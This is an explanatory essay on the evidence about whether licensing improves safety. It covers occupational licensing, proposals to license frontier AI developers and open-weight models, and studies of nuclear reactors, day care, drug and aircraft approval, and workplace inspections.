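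The effect on the whole economy is harder to judge. Americans change occupations less often than they did two decades ago. In a rough calculation published by the Cato Institute (2020), Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu attributed at least 7.7% of the decline to licensing. Most of the decline could therefore have other causes.

A license can also limit the number of license holders without a quota, if applicants must first attend an institution with few places. Conversable Economist quotes figures from the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson on American medicine. From 1980 to 2025, the population grew by 50%, but first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by only 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. The United States has 2.7 practicing doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

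### Licensing in 44 countries

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from the United States and Europe. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combines existing and new surveys to cover 44 countries. The typical country licenses about a quarter of its workers. The share is 14% in Denmark, 28% in the United States, almost 33% in Germany and 42.5% in India.

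Licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the method. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between American states, because people who obtain licenses may be more able or determined in ways that a survey doesn't record. Still, the 15% that Kleiner and Soltas found falls within this range.

Countries that license more tend to be poorer and worse governed, and to have more people working off the books. Hartley and Kleiner argue that if licensing were mainly about protecting consumers, it would be more common in well-governed countries. They think the pattern fits rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favors. Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026) goes further, arguing that we can rule out safety or quality as the reason for licensing because capable states such as Denmark and Sweden license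 relatively little.

That doesn't follow, because Germany, Australia and Israel are rich, well governed and heavily licensed. A country whose courts can't make a careless builder pay damages may also have more reason to license builders. Hartley and Kleiner say that their findings don't establish cause, and that weak institutions may lead to licensing rather than result from it.

The Indian survey may understate how many jobs legally require a license. The researchers counted workers as licensed if they said both that they held a license and that their job required one. As Marginal Revolution points out, they dropped people who said their job required a license they didn't have, assuming these people were confused. In India, many of them may have been working illegally. The survey also can't show how many license holders ever proved their competence.

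### Where licensing laws come from

A 1952 study by the Council of State Governments opened with a story, possibly invented, about tradesmen who asked a governor to license their trade. The governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly. "Governor, we're interested in a little of each," their spokesman replied. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* retells the story, and its findings largely support the spokesman's answer.

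In its model, a politician cares about both political contributions and public welfare. If the politician gives public welfare a weight of ψ, the result is the same as if unorganized people counted for ψ and members of a professional association counted for 1 + ψ. A member therefore counts twice as much as an unorganized person when ψ is 1, but only about 11% more when ψ is 9.

An association gains from a license because fewer people can enter the occupation and, if the training improves the service, customers will pay more for it. Associations therefore have reason to support both useful and useless licenses. They will favor adding requirements as long as their members' pay rises by more than the members' cost of complying. For society, the best point to stop is where another week of training costs the average worker more than it is worth to customers. Members who are exempt, or who find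 the training easier than newcomers do, will want to go past that point. The model therefore predicts licenses that are too strict, even in occupations where some license is worth having. It also predicts too little regulation where a requirement costs the organized group more than it costs the average worker.

In the study's data, which cover more than 250 occupations, the share of American employment that requires a license rose from about 6% in 1950 to more than 20%. States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies, and some of those repeals came after the occupation had almost vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. States later replaced more than half of the certification and registration laws with licensing, which is stricter.

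Risk helps explain which occupations states regulate. The researchers used descriptions of each job's tasks to score how serious a worker's errors could be and how much workers decide for themselves. An occupation one standard deviation above average on this score was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. States also tended to regulate riskier occupations first. Barbers and cosmetologists are conspicuous exceptions, since every state licenses them.

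Competition from immigrants also made regulation more likely. To separate its effect from other local changes, the researchers predicted how many immigrants would enter each occupation in each state. They based these predictions on where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and what work they did elsewhere. Before 1940, one additional predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the likelihood of regulation by about 11%. That is an enormous inflow, so ordinary ones would have had a smaller effect. Many of the laws also required American citizenship or English.

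The clearest evidence of political influence concerns state professional associations. The researchers collected the founding dates of 411 of them, in nine occupations including nursing, law and accounting. The probability that a state regulated an occupation rose by about 20 percentage points within five years of the association's founding, with no sign of a rise beforehand. There was no such effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing.

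These findings support the claim that incumbents obtain licenses by organizing, but not the claim that the licenses were useless. The model and the history best support the narrower claim that once a license exists, incumbents have reason to keep it and to make it harder to get.

### What licensing boards do

In most American states, the people who enforce a license also hold one. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, attended dozens of licensing board meetings in Tennessee for her 2025 book, *The Licensing Racket*. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), she described boards made up mainly of volunteers who spend a few days a quarter regulating their own profession.

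Allensworth also read a year of disciplinary decisions by a group of boards. Some boards were 10 times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work, usually filed by a license holder, than on a consumer's complaint about the kind of harm the license was supposed to prevent. Part of the gap may arise because it is easier to prove that someone lacks a license than that an auctioneer misdescribed a painting. But the boards also often dismissed consumers' complaints as business disputes.

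The medical board gave second, third and even fourth chances to doctors whose misconduct was much more serious. Its members worried about wasting a doctor's expensive training and leaving an area without care. They showed much less concern about access to care when deciding whom to admit. Requirements also rose over time. Tennessee's drug and alcohol counselors once needed about 1,500 hours of supervised work, then 3,000 and later 6,000.

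Allensworth heard board members talk about the standing of their profession more than about money, so reforms that ban bribery or financial conflicts wouldn't change how they see a colleague in trouble. Her evidence shows how licensing can keep newcomers out while doing little about dangerous people who already have a license. But it comes mainly from one state and from cases she chose to describe, so it doesn't show how common the worst failures are.

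### The case that an AI license would entrench incumbents

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raised similar concerns about licensing AI in 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that if only licensed companies may build the most capable models, a handful of companies will supply everyone else, which would itself be a safety problem. A security flaw in one model would affect thousands of products built on it. A job applicant whom the model ranked poorly could be rejected by every employer that used it. A few companies would also have great influence over what people can say and what they believe.

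Some critics of licensing described the lobbying for a license as regulatory capture already under way. They proposed instead that a varied group of academics, companies and nonprofits develop and test advanced models.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler draws a similar conclusion from his experience chairing the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017. The commission oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally received theirs on the understanding that they would promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler writes that the licenses created wealth, which gave the industry the political power to get these expectations gradually weakened or removed. He would keep the safety standards and new agency that Sam Altman proposed in 2023, but apply the standards to everyone who offers AI and drop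 the license.

Wheeler's example is better evidence of capture than of exclusion. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so a broadcasting license for one company shuts out another. But a government could give an AI license to every developer that met the standard.

Even so, meeting the standard may cost smaller developers a much larger share of their revenue. Suppose a safety team, secure facilities and the application cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $200 million. Exempting models already on the market would widen the gap, just as grandfathering existing workers puts new ones at a disadvantage.

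But a license could also hurt the leaders more than their rivals. If a regulator delayed a leading company's next model by six months, rivals would have time to catch up. Under the model of occupational licensing, we would then expect the leaders to resist and the license to be too weak. Altman turned against mandatory vetting two years after he proposed a license. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that leading companies always want one, though it doesn't show that his original proposal was disinterested.

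### Could small firms enter anyway?

Supporters of licensing can reply that computing costs already keep nearly everyone from developing frontier models. If a training run costs $500 million, a license that adds $20 million will exclude few companies that could have paid for the run alone. This is a good answer to complaints about fees, but a weaker one to concerns about delay and uncertainty. Investors may refuse to fund a $500 million run if a regulator might forbid the release of the resulting model. An established company can rely on revenue from existing products while it waits for approval, but a newcomer may have no products to sell. And if only a few approved organizations could test models, newcomers might have to queue.

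The reply also depends on training costs staying high, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls over time. AI as Normal Technology reports that the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. The essay's other example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of 2023. Its developers used 384 specialized chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $800,000 at the lowest rental price the essay gives, $1.44 per chip-hour.

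Language models may not follow the same path as image recognition, but if their training costs fell at the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. Many universities and small companies could then afford to train one.

A high licensing threshold would exempt small firms at first. But if the government ties the threshold to a fixed level of model capability, smaller and smaller firms will build models that cross it as costs fall. The license will then begin to exclude real competitors, and there will be too many developers to police. If the government instead raises the threshold as the frontier advances, small firms stay exempt, but anyone may build, without a license, models that once seemed dangerous enough to require one.

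Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. They intend this as a criticism, but a few years could be valuable if people used them to build defenses, such as by fixing software flaws that a new model could exploit. A rising threshold makes sense if the main danger comes when an ability is new, but it loses most of the protection if the ability remains just as dangerous after everyone has had time to prepare.

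With either kind of threshold, challengers just below it have the most to lose, because they would take on the full cost of a license just as they began to threaten the leaders. For small firms far below the threshold, the larger risk is indirect, because many build products on other companies' models and would pay more if there were fewer suppliers.

Wheeler, by contrast, objects that a high threshold leaves out too much. Smaller models can already produce fake audio and video, and a license for the largest developers wouldn't cover them. This is a reason not to rely on licensing alone. Wheeler himself notes that fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit them.

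### What would happen to open-weight models?

A license seems most likely to suppress competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Brookings calls such models a workaround to the dominance of the largest companies, because they are free and good enough for many uses. It also warns that people can modify them to do harm.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block customers and shut the model down if it loses its license. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't do any of this, because other people have copies. If a license required these controls, it would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold. If it required only testing before release, an open-weight developer could qualify, but the regulator couldn't undo a mistaken approval. The tests would also have to account for users who retrain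 the model to remove its safeguards.

A ban on the most capable open-weight models might be justified if the danger were severe enough. But it would reduce competition in exchange for safety, and supporters could no longer say that the license affected only a few companies without serious rivals. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat people who adapt an existing model. Requiring each of them to hold a license would burden the small firms that the threshold was supposed to spare.

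A license would control who trains new models domestically much better than who uses existing ones. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which is hard to hide, whereas a downloaded model can run on a private computer without anyone noticing. Wheeler compares unlicensed AI to pirate radio, but his agency could track down pirate stations with direction-finding equipment because broadcasting gave away their location. Users could also still download models from developers abroad.

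### Would an independent regulator be different?

AI companies don't have to be in charge of licensing themselves. In her interview with the Hoover Institution, Allensworth called the professional boards "born captured" and said that ordinary government officials do better. In Tennessee, a board dominated by funeral directors regulates funeral directors, while a public official regulates cemeteries, which also handle bodies and take payment years in advance. Allensworth finds the cemetery rules simpler and more reasonable. In Britain, at least half of the people who make decisions about regulating doctors are not doctors, and they are paid and trained for the work. These comparisons come from an informed observer and don't measure how many people each system protected, but they suggest that the worst features of licensing boards are avoidable.

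The Federal Communications Commission is a government agency, not a board of broadcasters, but by Wheeler's account its licenses still came to benefit the companies that held them. Keeping the industry off the board removes an obvious conflict of interest, but the industry can still lobby the agency and the legislature.

An AI regulator could face more of this pressure than most. Five large companies can coordinate without the kind of association that nurses needed before they could lobby effectively, and they have much of the expertise the regulator needs. But the companies that would lose from a license may also be powerful, whereas customers who overpay for haircuts have never had such a large ally. When Wheeler wrote, for example, Meta had built its strategy around releasing its models openly.

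Allensworth's method suggests one way to detect capture early. If an AI regulator published all of its decisions, outsiders could compare how often it acted against unlicensed developers with how often it acted on safety complaints about licensed ones.

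## Does licensing dangerous facilities and products make them safer?

An AI license would go to a company or a model, so its closest precedents are facility licenses and product approvals. Their effect on safety is harder to study than that of occupational licenses. For example, every commercial reactor in the United States needs a license, so researchers have no unlicensed reactors for comparison. They can only study whether a longer or stricter licensing process produced safer plants.

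### Longer reviews of nuclear reactors

When the United States was building most of its reactors, a utility needed a construction permit and then an operating license for each one. The permit let it start building, usually before the design was finished. The utility then applied for the license, and the regulator's staff reviewed the final design and safety analysis while construction continued. The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after that.

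If licensing made nuclear reactors safer, it probably did so mostly by changing plants that went on to operate. The regulator's staff asked for changes, and utilities routinely made them. As of 1978, according to Cohen in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, no application for a construction permit had been approved without design changes that the regulator required. Outright refusals played almost no part. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found no rejected applications, because utilities withdrew those that were unlikely to be approved. For example, utilities gave up on early plans for Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after the regulator's staff signaled that they viewed the plans unfavorably.

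Benson tested whether reactors that waited longer for their operating licenses ran more safely afterward. Benson measured safety by the number of reports that operators must file after events such as the failure of a safety system, an unplanned shutdown or a release of radiation above the legal limit. The data start in 1984, when the reporting rules became uniform, and cover 115 reactors until 2020, with 45,235 monthly observations in total. A review that took 1% longer was associated with about 0.4% fewer reports.

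Put another way, the expected number of reports is proportional to T^−0.4, where T is the length of the review in months. Operating licenses took an average of 21 months before July 1971, when a federal court ordered the regulator to prepare its own environmental assessment of each plant. Reactors under review at the time of that ruling took an average of 46 months. If the relation held for such a change, the number of reports would be

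(46 / 21)^−0.4 ≈ 0.73

times what it had been, a reduction of about 27%.

Benson compared reactors operating in the same year and adjusted for their age, size and type of owner, the experience of the firms that designed and built them, the politics of the state, and the number of reports from similar reactors. Other versions of the analysis, including one that adjusted for construction cost, gave figures between 0.27% and 0.51%.

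Even so, Benson says that the data and methods "do not answer these questions with credible causal identification." One problem is that the length of a review is a poor measure of how strict it was. Cohen notes that the regulator timed operating reviews to end when construction did. A utility that ran short of money and built slowly would therefore have had a long review, even if the staff paid little attention to it. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, construction stopped after the utility had applied for its operating licenses, and the two reactors there had some of the longest reviews. Adjusting for construction time didn't change the main estimate, which is reassuring, but it can't completely separate review length from construction time.

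Benson also tried five other measures of licensing activity, including the length of the construction permit review, the number of changes to each plant's safety analysis and the number of documents that state governments filed. None had a clear relationship with later safety. Scrutiny could have improved safety without producing such a relationship. A design that needed many changes may have started out worse than average and ended up average. The most important improvements, such as better emergency cooling, applied to every reactor of a given period, so their effect can't be seen by comparing reactors of the same period. But if close scrutiny made the difference, we would expect at least one or two of these five measures to be related to later safety.

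The estimate also compares reactors of roughly the same age, whereas review times rose mostly between one generation of reactors and the next. Benson calculates that the full increase, from 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for applications filed after it, would correspond to 42% fewer reports. Yet newer reactors, most of which had gone through much longer reviews, did not tend to file fewer reports than older ones. Both the 42% and the 27% therefore probably overstate the effect of longer reviews.

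Whatever the true figure, later improvements were much larger. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than it did in 1984. It already had its license for nearly all of that time, so the original review can't explain the change. Few of the reports concern serious incidents, so Benson's result is some evidence that careful review prevents minor failures, but little evidence about whether it prevents meltdowns.

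### What caused the delays, and what did they cost?

In the 1970s, supporters of nuclear power blamed licensing delays on opponents who used public hearings to obstruct new plants. Linda Cohen tested this with a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. The average wait rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 months for those filed in 1970, then fell somewhat. Local residents, campaign groups and state governments could formally join a case and object. Cohen sorted the objections into six kinds and estimated how much longer cases took when someone raised each kind.

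Objections about accidents, such as whether the emergency cooling would work, were associated with 11.2 extra months of licensing (standard error 3.5). Objections about quality control, evacuation plans and security were associated with about seven extra months. Procedural objections, such as claims that the licensing board was biased, didn't measurably lengthen cases, although 94% of the cases with well-funded opponents included them. Cohen concluded that licensing was slow mainly because the regulator was unsure whether reactors were safe. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, she warned that proposals to speed up licensing might make reactors more dangerous.

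This is a good answer to the charge of obstruction, but it doesn't show that the extra months made plants any safer. Cohen's own count shows that licensing boards upheld none of the 18 objections about accidents. The boards ruled that all of them were matters for general regulations, not individual cases. Cohen replies that the objections still led to more careful reviews, and that some contributed to rules that later applied to all plants. That is plausible, and the emergency cooling rules are an example. But Benson found no relationship between the length of a plant's construction permit review and its later safety, which suggests that longer reviews did little to make individual plants safer.

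Some of the delay was due to inefficiency. The Tennessee Valley Authority's application for its Hartsville plants took 32 months, even though nobody contested it. Government auditors found that about seven of those months were unnecessary. The regulator took 33 days to publish a short standard notice, and more than a year to set up and begin the public hearing. It took 26 months just to assemble a licensing board for another uncontested plant, Forked River in New Jersey.

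The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month's delay in a construction permit cost $3.6 million, or about a third of one percent of the cost of building the plant. At that rate, the 11 extra months in cases with objections about accidents cost about $40 million per plant, a little under 4% of the construction cost. The estimate included only interest and replacement electricity. More complete studies estimated about twice the monthly cost.

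Slow licensing also discouraged new designs. Utilities had good reason to reuse an approved design, and some obtained permits for several identical units that they didn't plan to finish for up to a decade. The only gas-cooled reactor in Cohen's account, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, waited 23 months for a permit when that year's average was 13. A regulator that knows one design well will take longer to review a different one, even if the new design is safer.

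Neither Benson nor Cohen counts the effects of reactors that utilities never built. If utilities substituted coal plants for them, the harm from air pollution could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer minor incidents at the reactors that did open. But licensing was only one reason utilities canceled orders for reactors, along with high interest rates, weaker demand for electricity and enormous cost overruns.

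### Profit-seeking owners under the same license

Safety improved at American nuclear reactors that came under more commercial pressure, contrary to the common assumption that such pressure makes companies neglect safety. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those the utilities kept. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports that the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and exposed workers to less radiation, though the estimates are noisy because such events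 are rare.

The new owners also ran their plants more, and other researchers found that output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales. Hausman thinks the same incentive explains both results. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of money each day it is shut down. Better maintenance prevents both lost output and accidents.

The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the data on emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Benson used operators' reports instead of shutdowns and found that reactors with the new type of owner filed about a sixth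 fewer reports, but cautions against treating this as an effect of the sale. The studies give no sign that the new owners were less safe, and only weak evidence that they were safer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated both groups of reactors throughout, so the comparison doesn't show how safe reactors would be without licensing. Hausman's explanation also depends on strict regulation. Owners lose money from unsafe operation partly because the regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, and she doubts the result would hold under weaker safety rules. If the government can suspend a license, a safety problem is also an immediate financial problem for the owner.

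This incentive is not always strong enough. The law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophic accident, so the owner has too little reason to prevent one. The threat of a shutdown is also weak when an owner already plans to close the plant, because the owner has few future profits to lose. None of these studies could measure the risk of a catastrophic accident directly. They counted smaller events, on the assumption that plants with fewer of them are also less likely to have a catastrophic accident.

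### Who runs the day care center

There are far more day care centers than reactors, and American states impose different licensing conditions on them and change those conditions at different times, so researchers can study each condition separately. *Accidents Will Happen?* (Currie and Hotz, 2001) examined rules on the education of the person in charge, the number of children per caregiver, liability insurance and inspections. The number of states with a minimum education rule rose from 26 in 1983 to 50 in 1998, counting the District of Columbia as a state.

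Currie and Hotz began with a national survey in which mothers reported accidents that needed medical attention. It covered 6,828 children aged one to five, for an average of about seven quarters each. In a typical quarter, 2.9% of the children had such an accident. Simply comparing places with different rules is unreliable, because some mothers are much more likely than others to see a doctor about a bump, or to remember it later. Currie and Hotz therefore followed each child over time and looked at what happened when the state's rules changed.

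By this method, an education requirement reduced the chance of an accident in a given quarter by 2.1 percentage points, or 72% of the average rate. The reduction was concentrated among children aged one to three, who presumably need the closest supervision. It was also larger when the mother worked, as we would expect if better child care was the cause.

But the size of the effect is very hard to believe. Among the children aged one to three whose care the survey recorded, only about 9% of the quarters involved a day care center or preschool, and another 27% involved some other caregiver, such as a relative or a neighbor. Even a rule that prevented every accident to all of these children, including accidents at home, would have reduced the total by only about 36%. Mothers probably underreported their use of child care, since many who reported none were working, and a good caregiver might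 teach parents about safety. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a 72% reduction. The pattern across ages and working mothers makes some benefit likely, but it must be much smaller than the estimate.

The researchers also used death records from 1983 to 1998. They used children aged five to nine as a comparison group, because day care rules should matter much less for them than for children under five. They estimated that education requirements prevented 7.8 deaths a year for every 100,000 children under five. The rules were not significantly related to deaths from cancer or deaths of car passengers, which day care could hardly have affected.

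Again the direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because a rule about caregivers can't prevent more deaths in child care than occur there. In the same records, accidents other than those to car passengers killed about 21.5 of every 100,000 children aged nine or under each year, with a somewhat higher rate among the youngest. Currie and Hotz cite an estimate that a fifth of such deaths among young children happened in child care, which would be only four or five per 100,000 each year.

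The rule's exact requirement is also unclear. Currie and Hotz usually describe it as a high school education for the head caregiver, but in the notes to their data they describe it as more than a high school degree. In the published version, *Accidents will happen?* (2004), they report that requiring more education of day care center directors reduced injuries. In every description, the rule applies only to the person in charge.

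The rules that most directly addressed safety did worse. Requirements for insurance and for more than one inspection a year didn't consistently reduce injuries. In the survey, frequent inspections were associated with fewer accidents among young children, but the reduction was just as large for children whose mothers stayed at home, which suggests that something else about those states was responsible. In the death records, young children in states that required insurance or frequent inspections were more likely to die in accidents that didn't involve cars. Currie and Hotz suspect that these rules drove children out of licensed care without making that care safer.

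### Children who lose their places

Currie and Hotz's data on families' choices support this suspicion. Insurance requirements made every group of families they examined less likely to use day care centers and preschools. Education requirements did the same for white children and the children of more educated mothers, and frequent inspections made black children less likely to be in any child care. After states introduced education requirements, cars killed more young pedestrians. Currie and Hotz think such deaths are more likely in informal care, for example when a neighbor takes a child along on errands.

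Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, found a similar pattern among the centers themselves. They used government records of child care businesses from 1987, 1992 and 1997, and adjusted for permanent differences between states and, where possible, between centers. Introducing or tightening rules reduced the number of centers, especially in poorer areas, and the surviving centers didn't expand by hiring more staff. When states required more staff per child in centers, small home day cares earned more, probably because they took in some of the children who had lost places.

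The same rules increased the share of centers that met a national accrediting organization's standards, mostly in richer areas. This share measures quality, not injuries, and it can rise simply because the worst centers close. Whether centers improved or the worst ones closed hardly matters to families who can afford the remaining centers, but families who can't afford them don't benefit from the better care there.

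Estimates differ widely on how dangerous the alternatives are. Suppose a rule makes centers 10% safer but leads some children to leave. In Currie and Hotz's survey, 2.8% of children in centers and preschools had an accident in a given quarter, compared with 3.1% of other children. At those rates, the rule would prevent injuries overall unless nearly half of the children left. But they cite an earlier Atlanta study that found 14.3 injuries a year per 100 children in day care and 35 per 100 in the wider community. At those rates, the benefit would disappear once about one child in 15 left. Neither comparison is ideal, because families who use day care differ from those who don't, and no child spends the whole day there.

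The estimate from death records partly avoids this difficulty because, like the estimate for midwives, it includes people who lost access to licensed care. It still shows a net benefit from the education rule, although the size of that benefit is implausibly large.

Currie and Hotz also estimated that the rule would cost about $30.7 million a year for every 100,000 children if states had to raise the pay of every head teacher from the typical wage of a woman without a high school education to that of a woman with one. At 7.8 lives saved, that is $3.9 million per life, which was comparable to the cost of other child safety rules at the time. If the rule prevented only a quarter as many deaths, it would cost more than $15 million per life, though it might still be worthwhile for its effect on how much children learn.

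### Approving drugs, devices and aircraft

Research on drug approval has focused on the trade-off between speed and care. A 1992 law let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the agency's most serious safety warning.

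Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these figures are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Agency officials disputed some of the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same general pattern in a 2012 study. If the pattern is real, the quality of a review depends partly on whether reviewers have enough time. A regulator facing a deadline may approve a product that it would have rejected after another month's work.

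Yet the same law probably saved more years of life than it took away. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Using worst-case assumptions about every drug that the agency reviewed under the new system and that later left the market for safety reasons, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost. Patients who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than patients killed by one, so a regulator that responds to public blame will tend to be too slow.

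Medical devices give some evidence on what happens when a government relaxes its requirements. The Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes, reviews the riskiest most heavily, and sometimes moves a type of device to a class with lighter requirements. Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types that moved with similar ones that didn't. After the move, companies developed more new devices of those types, and more firms entered the market. Deaths and serious injuries from defective devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell. Rogers suggests that lighter regulation exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits, which gave them a stronger reason to take care.

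However, the agency tends to relax the rules for device types that it already understands well and considers relatively safe. So Rogers's result is a good reason to lighten review as experience with a product accumulates, but it is much weaker evidence about a new type of product whose dangers nobody yet knows.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approval can fail when the regulator relies heavily on the company. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software, that the employees acting for the regulator had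 conflicts of interest, and that the regulator had failed to supervise them properly.

We can't estimate how often delegation causes accidents from an investigation of one failure. The regulator had delegated parts of this work for decades, during which flying became much safer, and it may never be able to hire enough engineers to do everything itself. But it did not fully understand the software it was approving, which Boeing's own employees understood best.

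## Does safety come from the entry test or from inspection afterwards?

A license combines an entry test with later supervision, and most of the studies so far measure the two together. Workplace inspections in the United States let researchers study supervision alone. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), or from an equivalent state agency, can arrive at a factory unannounced and cite the owner for hazards. The factory doesn't need a workplace-safety license to open, so an entry test can't explain any fall in injuries after these visits.

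### Random inspections of workplaces

Inspectors usually visit workplaces where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, even if inspections help. California reduced this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the state had not chosen. Inspection reduced injury rates by 9.4% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8% to 51%). The study found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

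The comparison was less random than the study's title suggests. The researchers didn't know which firms had been in California's random draw, so they chose a comparison group from the same industries and regions. The Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

OSHA later ran something closer to a true lottery. Each year it listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, software chose workplaces at random. The same three researchers studied 13,251 of these workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, the analysis they had committed to in advance showed 3% fewer serious injuries over four years at workplaces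 the lottery chose than at those it didn't. The reduction was 4% after adjusting for the fifth of chosen workplaces that inspectors never reached. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger figure of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the gap arises because the lottery changed the chance of an inspection by only 54 percentage points. By the end of the four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 24% of the others. A 3% difference between the groups therefore implies an effect of roughly 3 / 0.54, or 5.6%, per inspection. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the longer period and other changes to the analysis. The true effect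 is probably between 4% and 9%.

Employers reported these injuries themselves, which is a weakness. After an inspection, a firm might keep better records, which would hide an improvement, or leave out injuries to avoid another visit. Johnson and colleagues therefore focused on injuries that kept someone off work, which are harder to leave out. The California study used insurance claims instead and found a similar reduction, so false reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

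Even the lower estimate of injuries prevented could justify the cost of an OSHA inspection. Arnold Ventures puts that estimate at 0.8 injuries per inspection and the cost to OSHA at about $3,400. Johnson and colleagues calculate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500, so an inspection would prevent about $43,000 of harm. But this leaves out what employers spend on compliance, which may be much more than the cost of the inspector's time.

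### Where to send the inspectors

OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so it matters a lot which ones they choose. In the lottery years, OSHA built its lists from old records. The 2008 list, for example, was based on injuries from 2006, and a workplace with many injuries that year may simply have been unlucky.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did with the same number of inspections, and that inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, puts the gain at up to 16,000 more injuries prevented over a decade. These estimates are calculated from past data, and no agency had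 tried targeting inspections this way.

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list with workplaces just below it. An inspection reduced injuries that kept people from their normal duties by about 1.6 per 100 full-time workers a year, or about 20%. This estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, and a consulting firm that used the same method on a single year of data found no significant effect. Li and Singleton also judged that the costs to OSHA and employers offset the gains.

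Extra inspections can achieve little if they go to the wrong places. In an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Officials had already been concentrating on the worst polluters. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

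### Hospitals that score better

The evidence from health care is much thinner. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) is a review of controlled studies of inspection, written for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It found only two studies that met its criteria, and rated the certainty of the evidence from both as very low.

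One was a randomized trial in 20 South African public hospitals. Over two years, inspected hospitals raised their average score on an accreditation body's standards from 48% to 78%, while the others stayed at 43%. But the median improvement on eight separate indicators of care quality was only 2.4%, and the trial didn't measure deaths or patients' health. The hospitals may have learned to meet the inspectors' standards without helping patients much, although a trial this small could easily miss a real benefit.

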